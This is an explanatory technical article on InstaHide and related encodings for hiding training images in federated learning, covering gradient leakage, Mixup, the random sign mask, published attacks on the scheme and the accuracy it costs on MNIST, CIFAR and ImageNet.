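# Hiding training inputs in distributed deep learning: what it costs in accuracy and how well it resists attack

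## Why disguise the training data if it never leaves its owner?

Distributed deep learning trains a single neural network on data that several parties hold separately. In its best-known form, federated learning, each party keeps its data on its own machines and shares only numbers that describe how the network should change. Those numbers can reveal the data. One family of defenses therefore encodes, or disguises, every training example before it enters the network, by mixing it with other examples, masking it, scrambling it under a secret key or passing it through a secret network. The best-documented encoding is InstaHide, a 2020 method that blends several images and then flips the signs of pixels at random. Many authors call the result "encrypted", but "encoded" is safer because the result does not have the guarantees of standard encryption.

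Suppose three hospitals want one classifier that recognises pneumonia on chest X-rays. None has enough images alone, and pooling their images on one server may violate privacy laws such as HIPAA in the United States or the GDPR in Europe. *InstaHide* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2020) starts from much the same situation.

### One round of federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name and its standard procedure. They had phones in mind, but the steps are the same for hospitals:

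1. A central server sends the current weights of the network, $w_t$, to the hospitals.
2. Each hospital runs a batch of its own X-rays through the network and measures the error of the predictions with a loss function.
3. Hospital $k$ computes the gradient $g_k$ of that loss: for every weight in the network, one number that says how fast the loss rises or falls as that weight changes.
4. It sends $g_k$ to the server. The X-rays stay where they are.
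5. The server averages the gradients, giving each hospital influence in proportion to its number of images $n_k$ out of the total $n$, and takes a small step of size $\eta$ against the average: $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} g_k$.

Then the next round begins. In a common variant called federated averaging, each hospital takes several such steps on its own before sending back the changed weights, which reduces communication.

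McMahan and colleagues argued that an update can never contain more information than the raw data, which is a theorem. They also expected it to contain much less in general, but they already knew of an exception. If a model's inputs are simple word counts, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words a user has typed.

### What a gradient gives away

A single fully connected layer is enough to show the leak. Let one neuron in it compute $z = w \cdot x + b$, where $x$ is the input image as a list of pixel values, $w$ the neuron's weights and $b$ its bias, a constant that it adds. Write $\delta$ for the error signal at the neuron, that is, the derivative of the loss with respect to $z$. The chain rule then gives

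$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \delta\, x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \delta .$$

The weight gradient is the input multiplied by the error, and the bias gradient is the error alone. Anyone who has both can divide the first by the second to recover the image, as long as the error is not zero. For an image of three pixels with values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and an error of −0.4, the hospital sends −0.08, −0.36 and −0.20 for the weights and −0.4 for the bias. Dividing each weight gradient by −0.4 returns the pixels exactly.

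*Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption* (Phong, Aono and colleagues, 2017) was early to point out that shared gradients can leak local data to the server. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) proved that the gradients of a fully connected network uniquely determine its input, provided that some error signal reaches each layer.

Hospitals would normally average the gradient over a batch of images, which protects them somewhat. Diana, Nusser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cutting Through Privacy* that the same division then returns $\sum_j \alpha_j x_j$, where each image's share $\alpha_j$ is its error divided by the sum of the errors. The attacker therefore sees the batch's X-rays laid over one another. But many neurons respond to only some inputs, and if just one image in the batch activates a given neuron, the division returns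 that image unblended.

Most image classifiers begin with convolutional layers, where an attacker cannot recover the pixels by division. The attacker must instead search for an image whose gradient matches the observed one, a method called gradient inversion. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, recovered small images almost pixel for pixel this way, and Geiping and colleagues recovered recognisable photographs from a deep, fully trained network.

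Researchers disagree about how far this threatens a real hospital. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, judged image recovery by such a search "improbable" in modern, performance-optimised networks, even with one image per batch. Their finding assumes an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but studies what it receives, and it excludes attackers who have a learned model of what the private images look like. When Diana and colleagues let the server cheat by choosing the weights it sends out, they recovered batches of up to 4,096 examples perfectly.

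Regulators have to make decisions while this dispute is unresolved. In 2022 the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) advised two healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, that wanted to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. According to the *English Summary* of the case, IMY judged that the two would disclose personal data to each other when they combined their models, because invasive attacks could extract such data, though the process would be cumbersome. Nobody had carried out an attack, and the pilot used no real personal data, according to IMY's *Decentraliserad AI inom hälso- och sjukvården* (2023). The model also worked on patient records, not images. Even so, Valadi and colleagues report that the project was not extended.

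Encoding the training data changes what gradients can leak. If the hospitals train on disguised X-rays, an attacker who inverts a gradient perfectly obtains a disguised X-ray. The protection then depends on how good the disguise is and who the attacker is.

### What an attacker sees and what counts as success

Sometimes the attacker holds the encoded data. Hospitals with little computing power might send their encoded images to a central server that does all the training, a use that InstaHide proposes. Whoever runs the server can then compare the encodings with one another, with no time limit.

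In ordinary federated learning, the server or an eavesdropper has access only to the gradients that the hospitals compute from encoded images. To recover a patient's X-ray, either would have to reconstruct the encoded image from the gradients and then undo the encoding.

Someone who uses the finished classifier sees neither. They may have its weights (white-box access) or only its answers to their queries (black-box access). That can still be enough to learn something about the training data. *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys such attacks, including some that approximate a face from the training set of a face-recognition system.

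The gradients are computed from the encoded data, and the finished model is computed from the gradients. An encoding that protects the images from someone who holds all the encodings therefore also protects them from someone who sees only the gradients or the model. But an encoding that fails under direct inspection may still protect the images in practice when an attacker sees only gradients, and defenders of a broken scheme can reasonably fall back on that argument. Any claim that an encoding is secure or broken therefore needs to specify what the attacker can see.

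It also needs a definition of success. *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (Carlini, Deng and colleagues, 2020) defines two. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker must output an image within some chosen distance of a private image. In a distinguishing attack, the attacker only has to tell which of two candidates was in the training set. For example, the attacker picks two X-rays with the same label, such as pneumonia. A referee tosses a coin to choose which one to put in the training set, encodes the set and gives the attacker the result. The attacker then guesses which X-ray was used. If the guess is correct with probability $p$, the attacker's advantage is $p - \tfrac12$, so random guessing has an advantage of zero.

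Distinguishing can cause real harm, such as confirming that a particular person's scan is in a hospital's pneumonia data. Cryptographers also hold encryption to the standard of resisting it. Resistance to reconstruction is a much lower bar, and Carlini and colleagues call it arguably the weakest form of privacy one could expect. A failed reconstruction therefore proves little about a scheme's privacy, although a successful one shows a serious flaw.

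### Three methods with guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much the output of a computation can depend on any one person. Formally, a randomised procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible outputs, $\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S]$. A small $\varepsilon$ means that the trained model would be much the same without a given patient. In deep learning, developers usually achieve this by capping each example's gradient and adding random noise. If the server adds the noise, the guarantee covers the finished model but not what the server has seen. If every hospital adds noise before sending, the guarantee covers the messages too, but the model loses more accuracy. When InstaHide appeared, Huang and colleagues put the loss even for the finished model at more than 20 per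 cent of test accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read. With addition, for example, combining two ciphertexts gives a ciphertext of the sum: $\mathrm{Enc}(a) \circ \mathrm{Enc}(b) = \mathrm{Enc}(a + b)$. A fully homomorphic scheme supports any computation. *A Survey on Deep Learning Techniques for Privacy-Preserving* (2019) recounts that Craig Gentry proposed the first such scheme in 2009, three decades after Rivest and colleagues asked whether one could exist. Addition alone is enough for averaging gradients, and Phong and colleagues built a system in which the server sums gradients it cannot read, with no loss of accuracy. However, the hospitals must decrypt the resulting model to use it, and *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang,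 Gupta and colleagues, 2021) points out that a curious participant can then try to attack the others through that model.

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a joint result while each learns nothing beyond that result. One simple building block is secret sharing, in which a hospital that holds the number 7 might split it into 12, −9 and 4 and give each party one piece. If the hospital draws the pieces at random in the right way, no piece reveals anything about the 7, yet the parties can add up their pieces from all the hospitals and publish only the total. Multiplication takes extra rounds of messages, and training a deep network takes a huge number of multiplications. The guarantee also doesn't limit what the result itself reveals. Carlini and colleagues note that a protocol whose agreed result was everybody's training data would satisfy it trivially, which is why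 multiparty computation and differential privacy complement rather than replace each other.

People looked for an alternative because adding noise lowers accuracy, while cryptography takes more computing time and needs special arrangements such as a shared system of public keys. An encoding works with existing training software because each hospital transforms its images during training and otherwise trains as before. InstaHide was intended as a light-weight method that makes it difficult to recover the original images, and its paper does not claim the strength of a cipher like RSA.

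### Two demands that pull apart

A network trained on encoded images should classify about as well as one trained on the originals. The encoding should also make it hard for someone who holds the encoded images to learn anything sensitive about the originals. Either requirement is trivial to meet alone, the first by leaving every image unchanged and the second by replacing every image with a blank.

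A partly disguised image retains information that both a classifier and an attacker can use. For a network to learn pneumonia from encoded X-rays, encodings of diseased lungs must differ from those of healthy lungs consistently across patients. The network learns these differences by gradient descent, without knowing the random choices behind each encoding. An attacker can also train a network, but for another task, such as detecting whether two encodings come from the same patient. Every encoding is designed in the hope that the classifier needs only coarse patterns, so that a transformation can preserve them while destroying the fine detail that would identify a patient.

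Testing that hope means measuring both demands, and usefulness is the easier one to measure. Test accuracy is the share of images held back during training that the network classifies correctly, and the fair comparison is with the same network trained on plain images. Small differences matter more than they seem to. The undefended network that Huang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 in 2021 reached 93.4 per cent, so a method that lowers accuracy by two points makes almost a third more mistakes.

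For concealment, researchers need to say how closely a reconstruction resembles the original. Comparing pixel by pixel works badly, because blurring an image changes its look a great deal and its pixel values only slightly. LPIPS, which Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, introduced, compares images as a trained neural network represents them. It feeds both images through the network, takes the activations $u_{l,p}$ and $v_{l,p}$ that the two images produce at each position $p$ of several layers $l$, scales them to unit length, averages the weighted squared differences within each layer and adds up the layers:

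$$\mathrm{LPIPS} = \sum_l \frac{1}{N_l} \sum_{p} \left\lVert w_l \odot (u_{l,p} - v_{l,p}) \right\rVert^2 .$$

Here $N_l$ is the number of positions in layer $l$, $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and the weights $w_l$ come from fitting the measure to human judgments about which of two distorted patches looks closer to an original. A score of zero means no difference, so a higher score for a reconstruction means less leakage. In the 2021 tests on the undefended network, Huang and colleagues gave the attacker some extra information, and its reconstructions had an average LPIPS of 0.19 from gradients of single images and 0.45 from batches of 16. The best reconstruction in those batches scored 0.18, however, so an individual patient's image could be exposed even when the batch average suggests less leakage.

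LPIPS is still a rough measure. When Zhang and colleagues tested trained networks on pairs of distorted patches, the networks' scores matched human judgments 67 to 69 per cent of the time, even before being fitted to those judgments. Plain pixel distance matched them 63 per cent of the time, and people agreed with one another about 74 per cent of the time. The gain over pixel distance is modest, and the patches showed blur, noise and compression, not the output of privacy attacks. *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images* (2023) examined images reconstructed by attacks and found only a weak correlation between human judgments of leakage and the usual measures, including LPIPS. A single score also doesn't show which details matter. A reconstructed X-ray could score as very different from the original and still show a fracture that would let a colleague recognise the patient.

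## How does InstaHide mix and mask an image?

InstaHide first blends images together. This step comes from Mixup, a training technique unrelated to privacy. Blending alone hides very little, and most of InstaHide's design addresses that weakness.

### Mixup

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed training classifiers on blends of two images so that they would generalise better. Take images $x_i$ and $x_j$ as lists of pixel values, with labels $y_i$ and $y_j$. Each label is itself a list, with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. Draw a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and train on

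$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda) x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j .$$

A blend of 60 per cent pneumonia X-ray and 40 per cent healthy X-ray gets the label "0.6 pneumonia, 0.4 healthy". A network trained on such blends learns to shift its answer gradually between examples instead of jumping from one class to another. On CIFAR-10, this training reduced the test error of a standard 18-layer network from 5.6 to 4.2 per cent.

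Write $k$ for the number of images in a blend and $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_k$ for the mixing weights, which are non-negative and sum to 1. The general formula is

$$\tilde{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lambda_j x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lambda_j y_j .$$

In preliminary experiments, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues found that blending three or more images took more computation without further improving accuracy, so the reason to use a larger $k$ is privacy.

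### Why blending alone hides little

Huang and colleagues' InstaHide paper analyses a form of Mixup that blends every image in a private set with $k-1$ random partners in each epoch, or pass through the training data. Every image also serves as a partner for others, so it enters $k$ blends per epoch and $kT$ blends over $T$ epochs, and an attacker can exploit this repetition.

The attack uses the inner product of two images, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding pixels. Suppose the hospital normalizes each image so that its pixels sum to zero and their squares sum to one. The inner product of an image with itself is then 1. For two unrelated images it should be close to 0, because the products are positive about as often as negative.

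Now compare two blends, $\tilde{a} = \sum_i \lambda_i a_i$ and $\tilde{b} = \sum_j \mu_j b_j$. Multiplying out gives

$$\langle \tilde{a}, \tilde{b} \rangle = \sum_i \sum_j \lambda_i \mu_j \langle a_i, b_j \rangle .$$

If the blends have no image in common, every term has an expected value of about zero. If they share one image $s$, its term is $\lambda_s \mu_s \langle s, s \rangle = \lambda_s \mu_s$ and the others still average about zero, so the expected inner product is about $\lambda_s \mu_s$.

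Huang and colleagues give $\lambda_s \mu_s / k$ instead. The extra factor $1/k$ makes the leak look smaller than it is, and it doesn't follow from their assumptions, since the images have length 1 and the weights already sum to 1. With four images in equal shares, the expected value is $1/16$, or about 0.063, but their formula gives 0.016. If the $d = 3{,}072$ pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image were independent, the inner product of two unrelated blends would fluctuate around zero with a standard deviation of $1/(k\sqrt{d})$, about 0.0045. A shared image would then stand out by 14 standard deviations rather than the 3.5 their formula implies. Pixels in real photographs are correlated, so a shared image stands out less, but the attack also worked in the experiments.

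Once attackers have found a group of blends that share an image, they can average the blends. The shared image is in every blend, while its partners vary and tend to cancel out. With $m$ blends of $k$ equally weighted images, the partners leave a residue about $\sqrt{(k-1)/m}$ times as strong as the shared image. Four-image blends over 50 epochs give $m = 200$ and a residue about 12 per cent as strong as the image.

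One possible fix is to encode each private image only once, with $k-1$ partners from a public dataset, and reuse that encoding in every epoch, so that no two encodings share a private image. To remove the partners, an attacker would apparently have to try every combination of $k-1$ images from the $N$ public ones. With the 14 million images of the full ImageNet collection and $k = 4$, there are about $10^{21}$ combinations.

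But attackers can test the public images one at a time. By the same derivation as before, the inner product of a public image $z$ with the blend is close to $z$'s weight if $z$ is in the blend, and close to zero otherwise. The weights are around $1/k$ and the noise is at most of order $\sqrt{k/d}$, so the test works when $k^3$ is much smaller than $d$. For four-image blends of CIFAR-10 size, $k^3$ is 64 and $d$ is 3,072. Huang and colleagues estimate that the attack takes about $Nk$ steps, or 56 million in this example, instead of $N^{k-1}$. The inner products also estimate the weights, so the attacker can subtract the public images, leaving a fainter copy of the private one.

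Huang and colleagues found no attack on one remaining arrangement, in which each image enters a single blend and all its partners are private. They did not conclude that this arrangement was safe, and it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 20 points. They warned that FaceMix, a 2019 scheme that blends the intermediate outputs of a network, may be open to the same attacks. If the layers before the blending are linear, blending their outputs gives the same result as blending the images first.

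### The mask

InstaHide keeps the blending and adds a random sign mask. At the start of each epoch, a hospital does the following for every X-ray in its training set:

1. It picks $k-1$ partner images at random.
2. It draws $k$ random numbers between 0 and 1 and rescales them to sum to 1, with no weight allowed above 0.65.
3. It adds up the $k$ images with these weights.
4. It tosses a fair coin for every pixel value to obtain a mask $\sigma$ of $+1$s and $-1$s, and multiplies the blend by the mask pixel by pixel: $\tilde{x} = \sigma \circ \sum_j \lambda_j x_j$.
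5. It averages the labels with the same weights, without masking them.
6. It trains on the encoded image and the averaged label.

The hospital makes all these choices again in the next epoch. Huang and colleagues call the partners and the mask a "one-time secret key", though nobody uses it to decode the images, because the network learns directly from the encoded versions. The encoding added less than 5 per cent to training time in their experiments.

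The cap on the weights prevents a single image from dominating. If one image had a weight of 0.95, the blend would be almost a copy of that image, and only the mask would protect it. Ordinary Mixup has no such cap. In their ImageNet experiments, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues chose settings that make lopsided weights common, because more even blending made the network underfit.

The labels stay readable because the network has to learn from them, but they also reveal something about the weights. If a four-image blend has the label "0.4 pneumonia, 0.6 healthy", the attacker knows that its pneumonia X-rays have a combined weight of 0.4.

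Pixel values in an image file are never negative, but before training, developers usually subtract the average brightness and divide by the typical spread. A negative value then marks a pixel darker than average, and flipping its sign makes the pixel brighter than average by the same amount.

Take four images with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. At one position their pixel values are 0.5, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.9, and at another they are −0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The blended values are

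$$0.4(0.5) + 0.3(-0.2) + 0.2(0.1) + 0.1(-0.9) = 0.07,$$
$$0.4(-0.6) + 0.3(0.4) + 0.2(0.2) + 0.1(0.1) = -0.07 .$$

The mask then turns the value at each of the two positions into 0.07 or −0.07 with equal probability. Both values keep their magnitude of 0.07, but nobody can tell which position was above average brightness and which was below.

The random mask is enough to defeat the simple attacks on Mixup. Let $\sigma$ and $\tau$ be the masks of two encodings whose blends are $\tilde{a}$ and $\tilde{b}$. The inner product of the encodings is $\sum_p \sigma_p \tau_p \tilde{a}_p \tilde{b}_p$, where $p$ runs over the pixels. Each product $\sigma_p \tau_p$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, so the expected inner product is zero even if the two blends are identical. A search through the public images fails for the same reason.

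The mask leaves the magnitude of every pixel value unchanged, though. An attacker can take absolute values to remove the mask's randomness without losing any other information. Conversely, anyone who has only the absolute values can attach random signs and get a valid InstaHide encoding. The mask therefore hides only one bit per pixel value, its sign. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, so their magnitudes tend to be similar too, which helps an attacker guess the signs.

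### Where the partner images come from

In inside-dataset InstaHide, all $k$ images come from the hospital's training set, and the mixed image's label is an average of all $k$ labels. The cross-dataset version mixes two private images with $k-2$ images from a public dataset such as ImageNet. This version treats the public images as unlabeled, so the network trains on a blend of only the two private labels. The weights of the two private images must sum to at least 0.3 to keep enough signal for learning.

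The cross-dataset version is more relevant for hospitals. CT and MRI scans often have uniform backgrounds and similar layouts, and Huang and colleagues note that such images don't conceal one another well. They recommend the inside-dataset version only for very large collections of varied, complex images. Using a public dataset also means the attacker must consider far more images that could have been mixed in, and hospitals can use one without exchanging anything with each other.

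Before mixing, the hospital cuts random patches from the public images, which multiplies the number of possible partners. It then discards flat patches, such as clear sky, because adding a nearly constant patch hides little. Huang and colleagues kept only patches in which SIFT, a standard algorithm for finding distinctive points in an image, found more than 40 such points. They recommend a $k$ of 4, 5 or 6 as a compromise between privacy and accuracy.

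Test images are normally encoded too, because the network was trained on masked blends and plain images look very different. The hospital encodes each test image ten times, with new partners, weights and mask each time, and averages the network's ten predictions. Averaging reduces the partners' influence on the result, since they change from one encoding to the next while the test image stays the same. Leaving test images unencoded makes little difference to accuracy on small CIFAR-10 images but severely reduces it on ImageNet.

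### The argument that it is secure

InstaHide is inspired by instance hiding, a cryptographic idea from 1987. Alice wants a powerful computer, Bob, to calculate $f(x)$ without learning $x$. If $f$ is linear, she can pick a random number $r$ for which she already knows $f(r)$, ask Bob for $f(x + r)$, and subtract $f(r)$. When all the arithmetic is modulo a prime, Bob learns nothing about $x$. For example, to hide $x = 3$ modulo 7 with $r = 6$, Alice sends 2, which every other value of $x$ was equally likely to produce.

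In InstaHide, the partner images and the mask take the place of $r$. For single bits, the mask is an exact analogue, because multiplying by a random sign has the same structure as adding a random bit modulo 2, which hides a bit completely. But a pixel also has a magnitude, which a random sign doesn't hide. The partner images aren't uniformly random, and InstaHide combines them by ordinary addition, which doesn't wrap around as modular addition does. InstaHide therefore lacks Alice's perfect secrecy and relies on the claim that undoing the encoding takes too much computation.

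Huang and colleagues considered two ways of undoing InstaHide by brute force. The attacker could search for the right set of $k-2$ public images among the $N$ available, which takes about $N^{k-2}$ attempts. If $N$ is roughly $10^7$, that is $10^{14}$ attempts for $k = 4$ and $10^{28}$ for $k = 6$. Or the attacker could guess the mask and then attack the blend as in Mixup, but the mask has $2^d$ possibilities, which is far too many to try for any real image.

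To argue that nothing much faster exists, Huang and colleagues used $k$-vector subset sum, the problem of finding which $k$ of $N$ known vectors were added to produce a given sum. An earlier theorem shows that, if the exponential time hypothesis holds, any algorithm for vectors with entries in a finite field, such as the integers modulo a prime, needs at least $\min\{2^{\Omega(d)}, N^{\Omega(k)}\}$ steps, where $\Omega$ hides a constant factor in the exponent. Under this hypothesis, 3-SAT, a basic logic puzzle with $n$ yes-or-no variables, takes time exponential in $n$. They also cited a conjecture that no algorithm can solve $k$-SUM, the version for single numbers, substantially faster than $N^{\lceil k/2 \rceil}$.

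Neither statement supports the estimate of $N^{k-2}$, even if it is true. The theorem leaves the constant in the exponent open. The conjectured bound for $k$-SUM is much lower than the number of steps in an exhaustive search, because a known shortcut lists all the sums of $k/2$ numbers and then looks for two that add up to the target. For the two public images in a four-image blend, the conjecture would guarantee only about $10^7$ steps, not $10^{14}$. The shortcut doesn't work directly on InstaHide, which adds unknown weights, two unknown private images and a mask, but the conjecture doesn't cover those complications either.

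Both assumptions have since proved false. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that one of its internal models found the core algorithm without human input. Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted the $k$-SUM conjecture for $k = 3$ with an algorithm that takes about $n^{1.9992}$ steps for $n$ integers. Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k*, then beat the conjectured bound for every odd $k$ with a randomised algorithm for integers.

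These results don't provide a practical attack on InstaHide. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm still amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow adds, in the blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), that a lower bound derived from the hypothesis may still be true, and that the algorithm brings nothing new for the subset-sum problem. The results do remove a theoretical argument for InstaHide, but that argument was already weak for another reason.

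The weak step in the argument is going from subset sum to images. The theorem concerns worst-case vectors, meaning that any fast algorithm fails on some inputs, but those inputs don't necessarily include photographs. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that "images are not worst-case vectors" and that an attack would have to exploit the difference.

Finding the public images in a Mixup blend is also a subset-sum problem, with weights added, but inner products solve it in about $Nk$ steps because unrelated images are nearly orthogonal. So InstaHide's protection can't come from the difficulty of subset sum. If InstaHide is harder to break than Mixup, the mask must be the reason, and the only bound for the mask is the $2^d$ guesses needed to try every combination of signs.

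Undoing InstaHide's encoding also resembles phase retrieval, the problem of recovering a signal from measurements that have lost their signs. Let the columns of a matrix $\Phi$ be all the private and public images, and let $w$ be a list of weights that is zero except for the $k$ images in the blend. The magnitudes of the encoded image's pixel values are then $|\Phi w|$. Fast methods can recover such a $w$, but only if $\Phi$ is known and has suitable properties. Huang and colleagues argued that these methods fail here because the attacker doesn't know the private columns of $\Phi$.

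### The attacks that its designers tried

No proof covered real images, so the case for InstaHide depended on experiments. Huang and colleagues first checked whether encodings of different images look statistically different. They made 400 encodings of each of ten images and compared seven simple statistics, including the mean, the spread and the values at four random positions. A standard test for differences between distributions gave average p-values between 0.37 and 0.76, which showed no sign of a difference. However, the test compares only one statistic at a time, so it would miss any pattern that involves many pixels together, the kind that neural networks detect well.

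Huang and colleagues next tested the mask. Following a suggestion by the security researcher Florian Tramèr, they trained a generative adversarial network, a type of image-producing network, to restore the missing signs. It had an architecture designed for colouring black-and-white photographs and was trained on 50,000 encodings with $k = 6$. A random mask flips about half the signs, and the network corrected about half of those, so about a quarter of the pixels still had the wrong sign. They judged this recovery insufficient for the attacks on Mixup, but that isn't obvious from the error rate alone. If the errors are spread evenly across the image, the quarter of pixels with wrong signs cancels another quarter with right ones, leaving half of the original inner product.

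They therefore ran the Mixup attacks on the partly unmasked images. For the averaging attack, they used 50 private images, each encoded 50 times with $k = 6$. When they told the attacker which encodings belonged together, averaging vaguely recovered images with flat areas or strong contrast, such as a truck and a frog, but could fail on a more textured picture of a deer. A more realistic attacker has to find the matching encodings first, which they simulated by picking the five most similar encodings according to SSIM, a standard formula for comparing the structure of two images. They considered the stronger attack feasible only for very small datasets, such as a hospital's 100 images.

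In the search for public partners, each encoding contained two private images and four from a public set of 10,000. The attacker ranked the public images by similarity to the unmasked encoding and kept the top 100. When the partners were randomly cropped patches, standard similarity formulas no longer applied, so Huang and colleagues trained a network to score similarity. At least one true partner reached the top 100 in about 5 per cent of cases, hardly better than the 4 per cent or so expected from picking 100 images at random. An attacker who succeeded would still face 3.9 million ways of choosing four images from the 100, and the other three partners might not be among them.

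The computer scientist Mark Braverman suggested an attack that needs no unmasking. Squaring a pixel removes its sign, so the attacker can compare squared pixels instead. For an encoding $\tilde{x}$ and each public image $s$, the attacker computes

$$v_s = \langle \tilde{x}^2, s^2 \rangle - \tfrac{1}{d} \lVert \tilde{x} \rVert^2 \lVert s \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\tilde{x}^2$ and $s^2$ are the images with every pixel squared. The second term is the value to expect if the large pixels of the two images fall in unrelated places. A high $v_s$ means that they tend to coincide, which suggests that $s$ is in the blend. For images with independent Gaussian pixels this would be devastating: with equal weights, $k = 4$ and CIFAR-10 dimensions, a true partner would stand out by about $\sqrt{d}/k$, or 14, standard deviations. Real images are far from Gaussian, and Huang and colleagues found that the method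 narrowed the search only slightly for $k = 4$ and hardly at all for $k = 6$.

These failures showed only that particular tools did not work. In the averaging attack, for instance, the attacker imperfectly unmasked the encodings and then matched them with a fixed formula. Nobody had trained a network to recognise when two masked encodings contain the same private image. To invite stronger attacks, Huang and colleagues published a challenge set of 5,000 encodings made from 100 private images, with public partners and $k = 6$. Carlini and colleagues trained a network to recognise shared private images and recovered the images.

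## How much accuracy is lost as more images are mixed?

In the 2020 experiments of Huang and colleagues, InstaHide lowered test accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points when it mixed four images. Mixing six lowered it by slightly less than one further point. The number of different encodings of each private image used in training seems to matter at least as much as $k$, the number of images mixed.

### The 2020 experiments

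Huang and colleagues trained networks on four standard image datasets: MNIST, which contains handwritten digits; CIFAR-10; CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes; and ImageNet, whose photographs are larger and usually sorted into 1,000 classes. They used ResNet-18 for MNIST and CIFAR-10, NasNet for CIFAR-100 and ResNeXt-50 for ImageNet, all convolutional networks that were a few years old at the time. They trained for 30 epochs on MNIST and 200 on each CIFAR dataset. In the cross-dataset version, they mixed MNIST digits with public images from CIFAR-10, and CIFAR photographs with patches of public images from ImageNet.

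They tested the inside-dataset version with every $k$ from 1 to 6 and the cross-dataset version with $k = 4$ and $k = 6$. The table shows the accuracies they reported as numbers, in per cent. The other inside-dataset results appear only in a graph. Each accuracy is the mean of five runs, except on ImageNet.

| Training images | Test images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
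| Plain | Plain | 99.5 | 94.8 | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| Inside-dataset, $k=4$ | Encoded | 98.2 | 91.4 | 73.2 | 72.6 |
| Inside-dataset, $k=4$ | Plain | 98.2 | 91.2 | 73.1 | 1.4 |
| Cross-dataset, $k=4$ | Encoded | 98.1 | 90.3 | 72.8 | – |
| Cross-dataset, $k=4$ | Plain | 97.8 | 90.7 | 73.2 | – |
| Cross-dataset, $k=6$ | Encoded | 97.4 | 89.6 | 72.1 | – |
| Cross-dataset, $k=6$ | Plain | 97.3 | 89.8 | 71.9 | – |

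The losses are much larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.3 points. On 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the plain network would make about 520 mistakes, the inside-dataset network with $k = 4$ about 860, and the cross-dataset network with $k = 6$ about 1,040, twice as many as the plain one. On MNIST the loss at $k = 4$ is only 1.3 points, but the error rate more than triples, from 0.5 to 1.8 per cent.

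Huang and colleagues report a total accuracy loss of 1.7 points on MNIST, 4.1 on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on CIFAR-100 with public partners and $k = 4$. They measured these losses on plain test images, but measured the losses for the inside-dataset version on encoded ones. On encoded test images, the cross-dataset losses are 1.4, 4.5 and 5.1 points, which are between 0.1 and 1.1 points larger than the losses with private partners. 
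Raising $k$ from 4 to 6 lowers accuracy by another 0.7 points on each dataset.

The choice of baseline makes InstaHide's accuracy loss look slightly too small, because a hospital with nothing to hide could train with ordinary two-image Mixup, which raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.4 points in tests by Zhang, Cisse and colleagues. Against that baseline, the loss at $k = 4$ would be closer to 5 points than 3.4. However, Huang and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of epochs for plain and encoded images, and settings chosen for the encoded ones might have narrowed the gap.

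For the hospitals, ImageNet is the most informative of the four collections, because X-rays are also large images. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 4.8 points with private partners and $k = 4$. Huang and colleagues didn't try public partners on ImageNet, because they considered the collection large enough to hide its own images. Their paper therefore has no accuracy figure for large images with public partners, which is the combination the hospitals would need.

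### Why two images can be better than one

With $k = 1$, InstaHide applies the mask without mixing any images. Going from $k = 1$ to $k = 2$ raised accuracy on both CIFAR datasets, even though the second image partly covers the first. Huang and colleagues took this as a sign that Mixup's usual benefit remains when the mask is applied.

At $k = 1$, every encoding of a photograph has the same magnitudes, and only the signs change from one epoch to the next. Once the network has learned to disregard the signs, it is in effect training on the same picture 200 times and can memorise it. At $k = 2$, the partner image and the mixing weights change every time. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 form about 1.25 billion pairs, each with a continuous range of possible weights, so the network almost never trains on the same blend twice. It has to rely on patterns that many images of a class share,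 which also help it classify new images.

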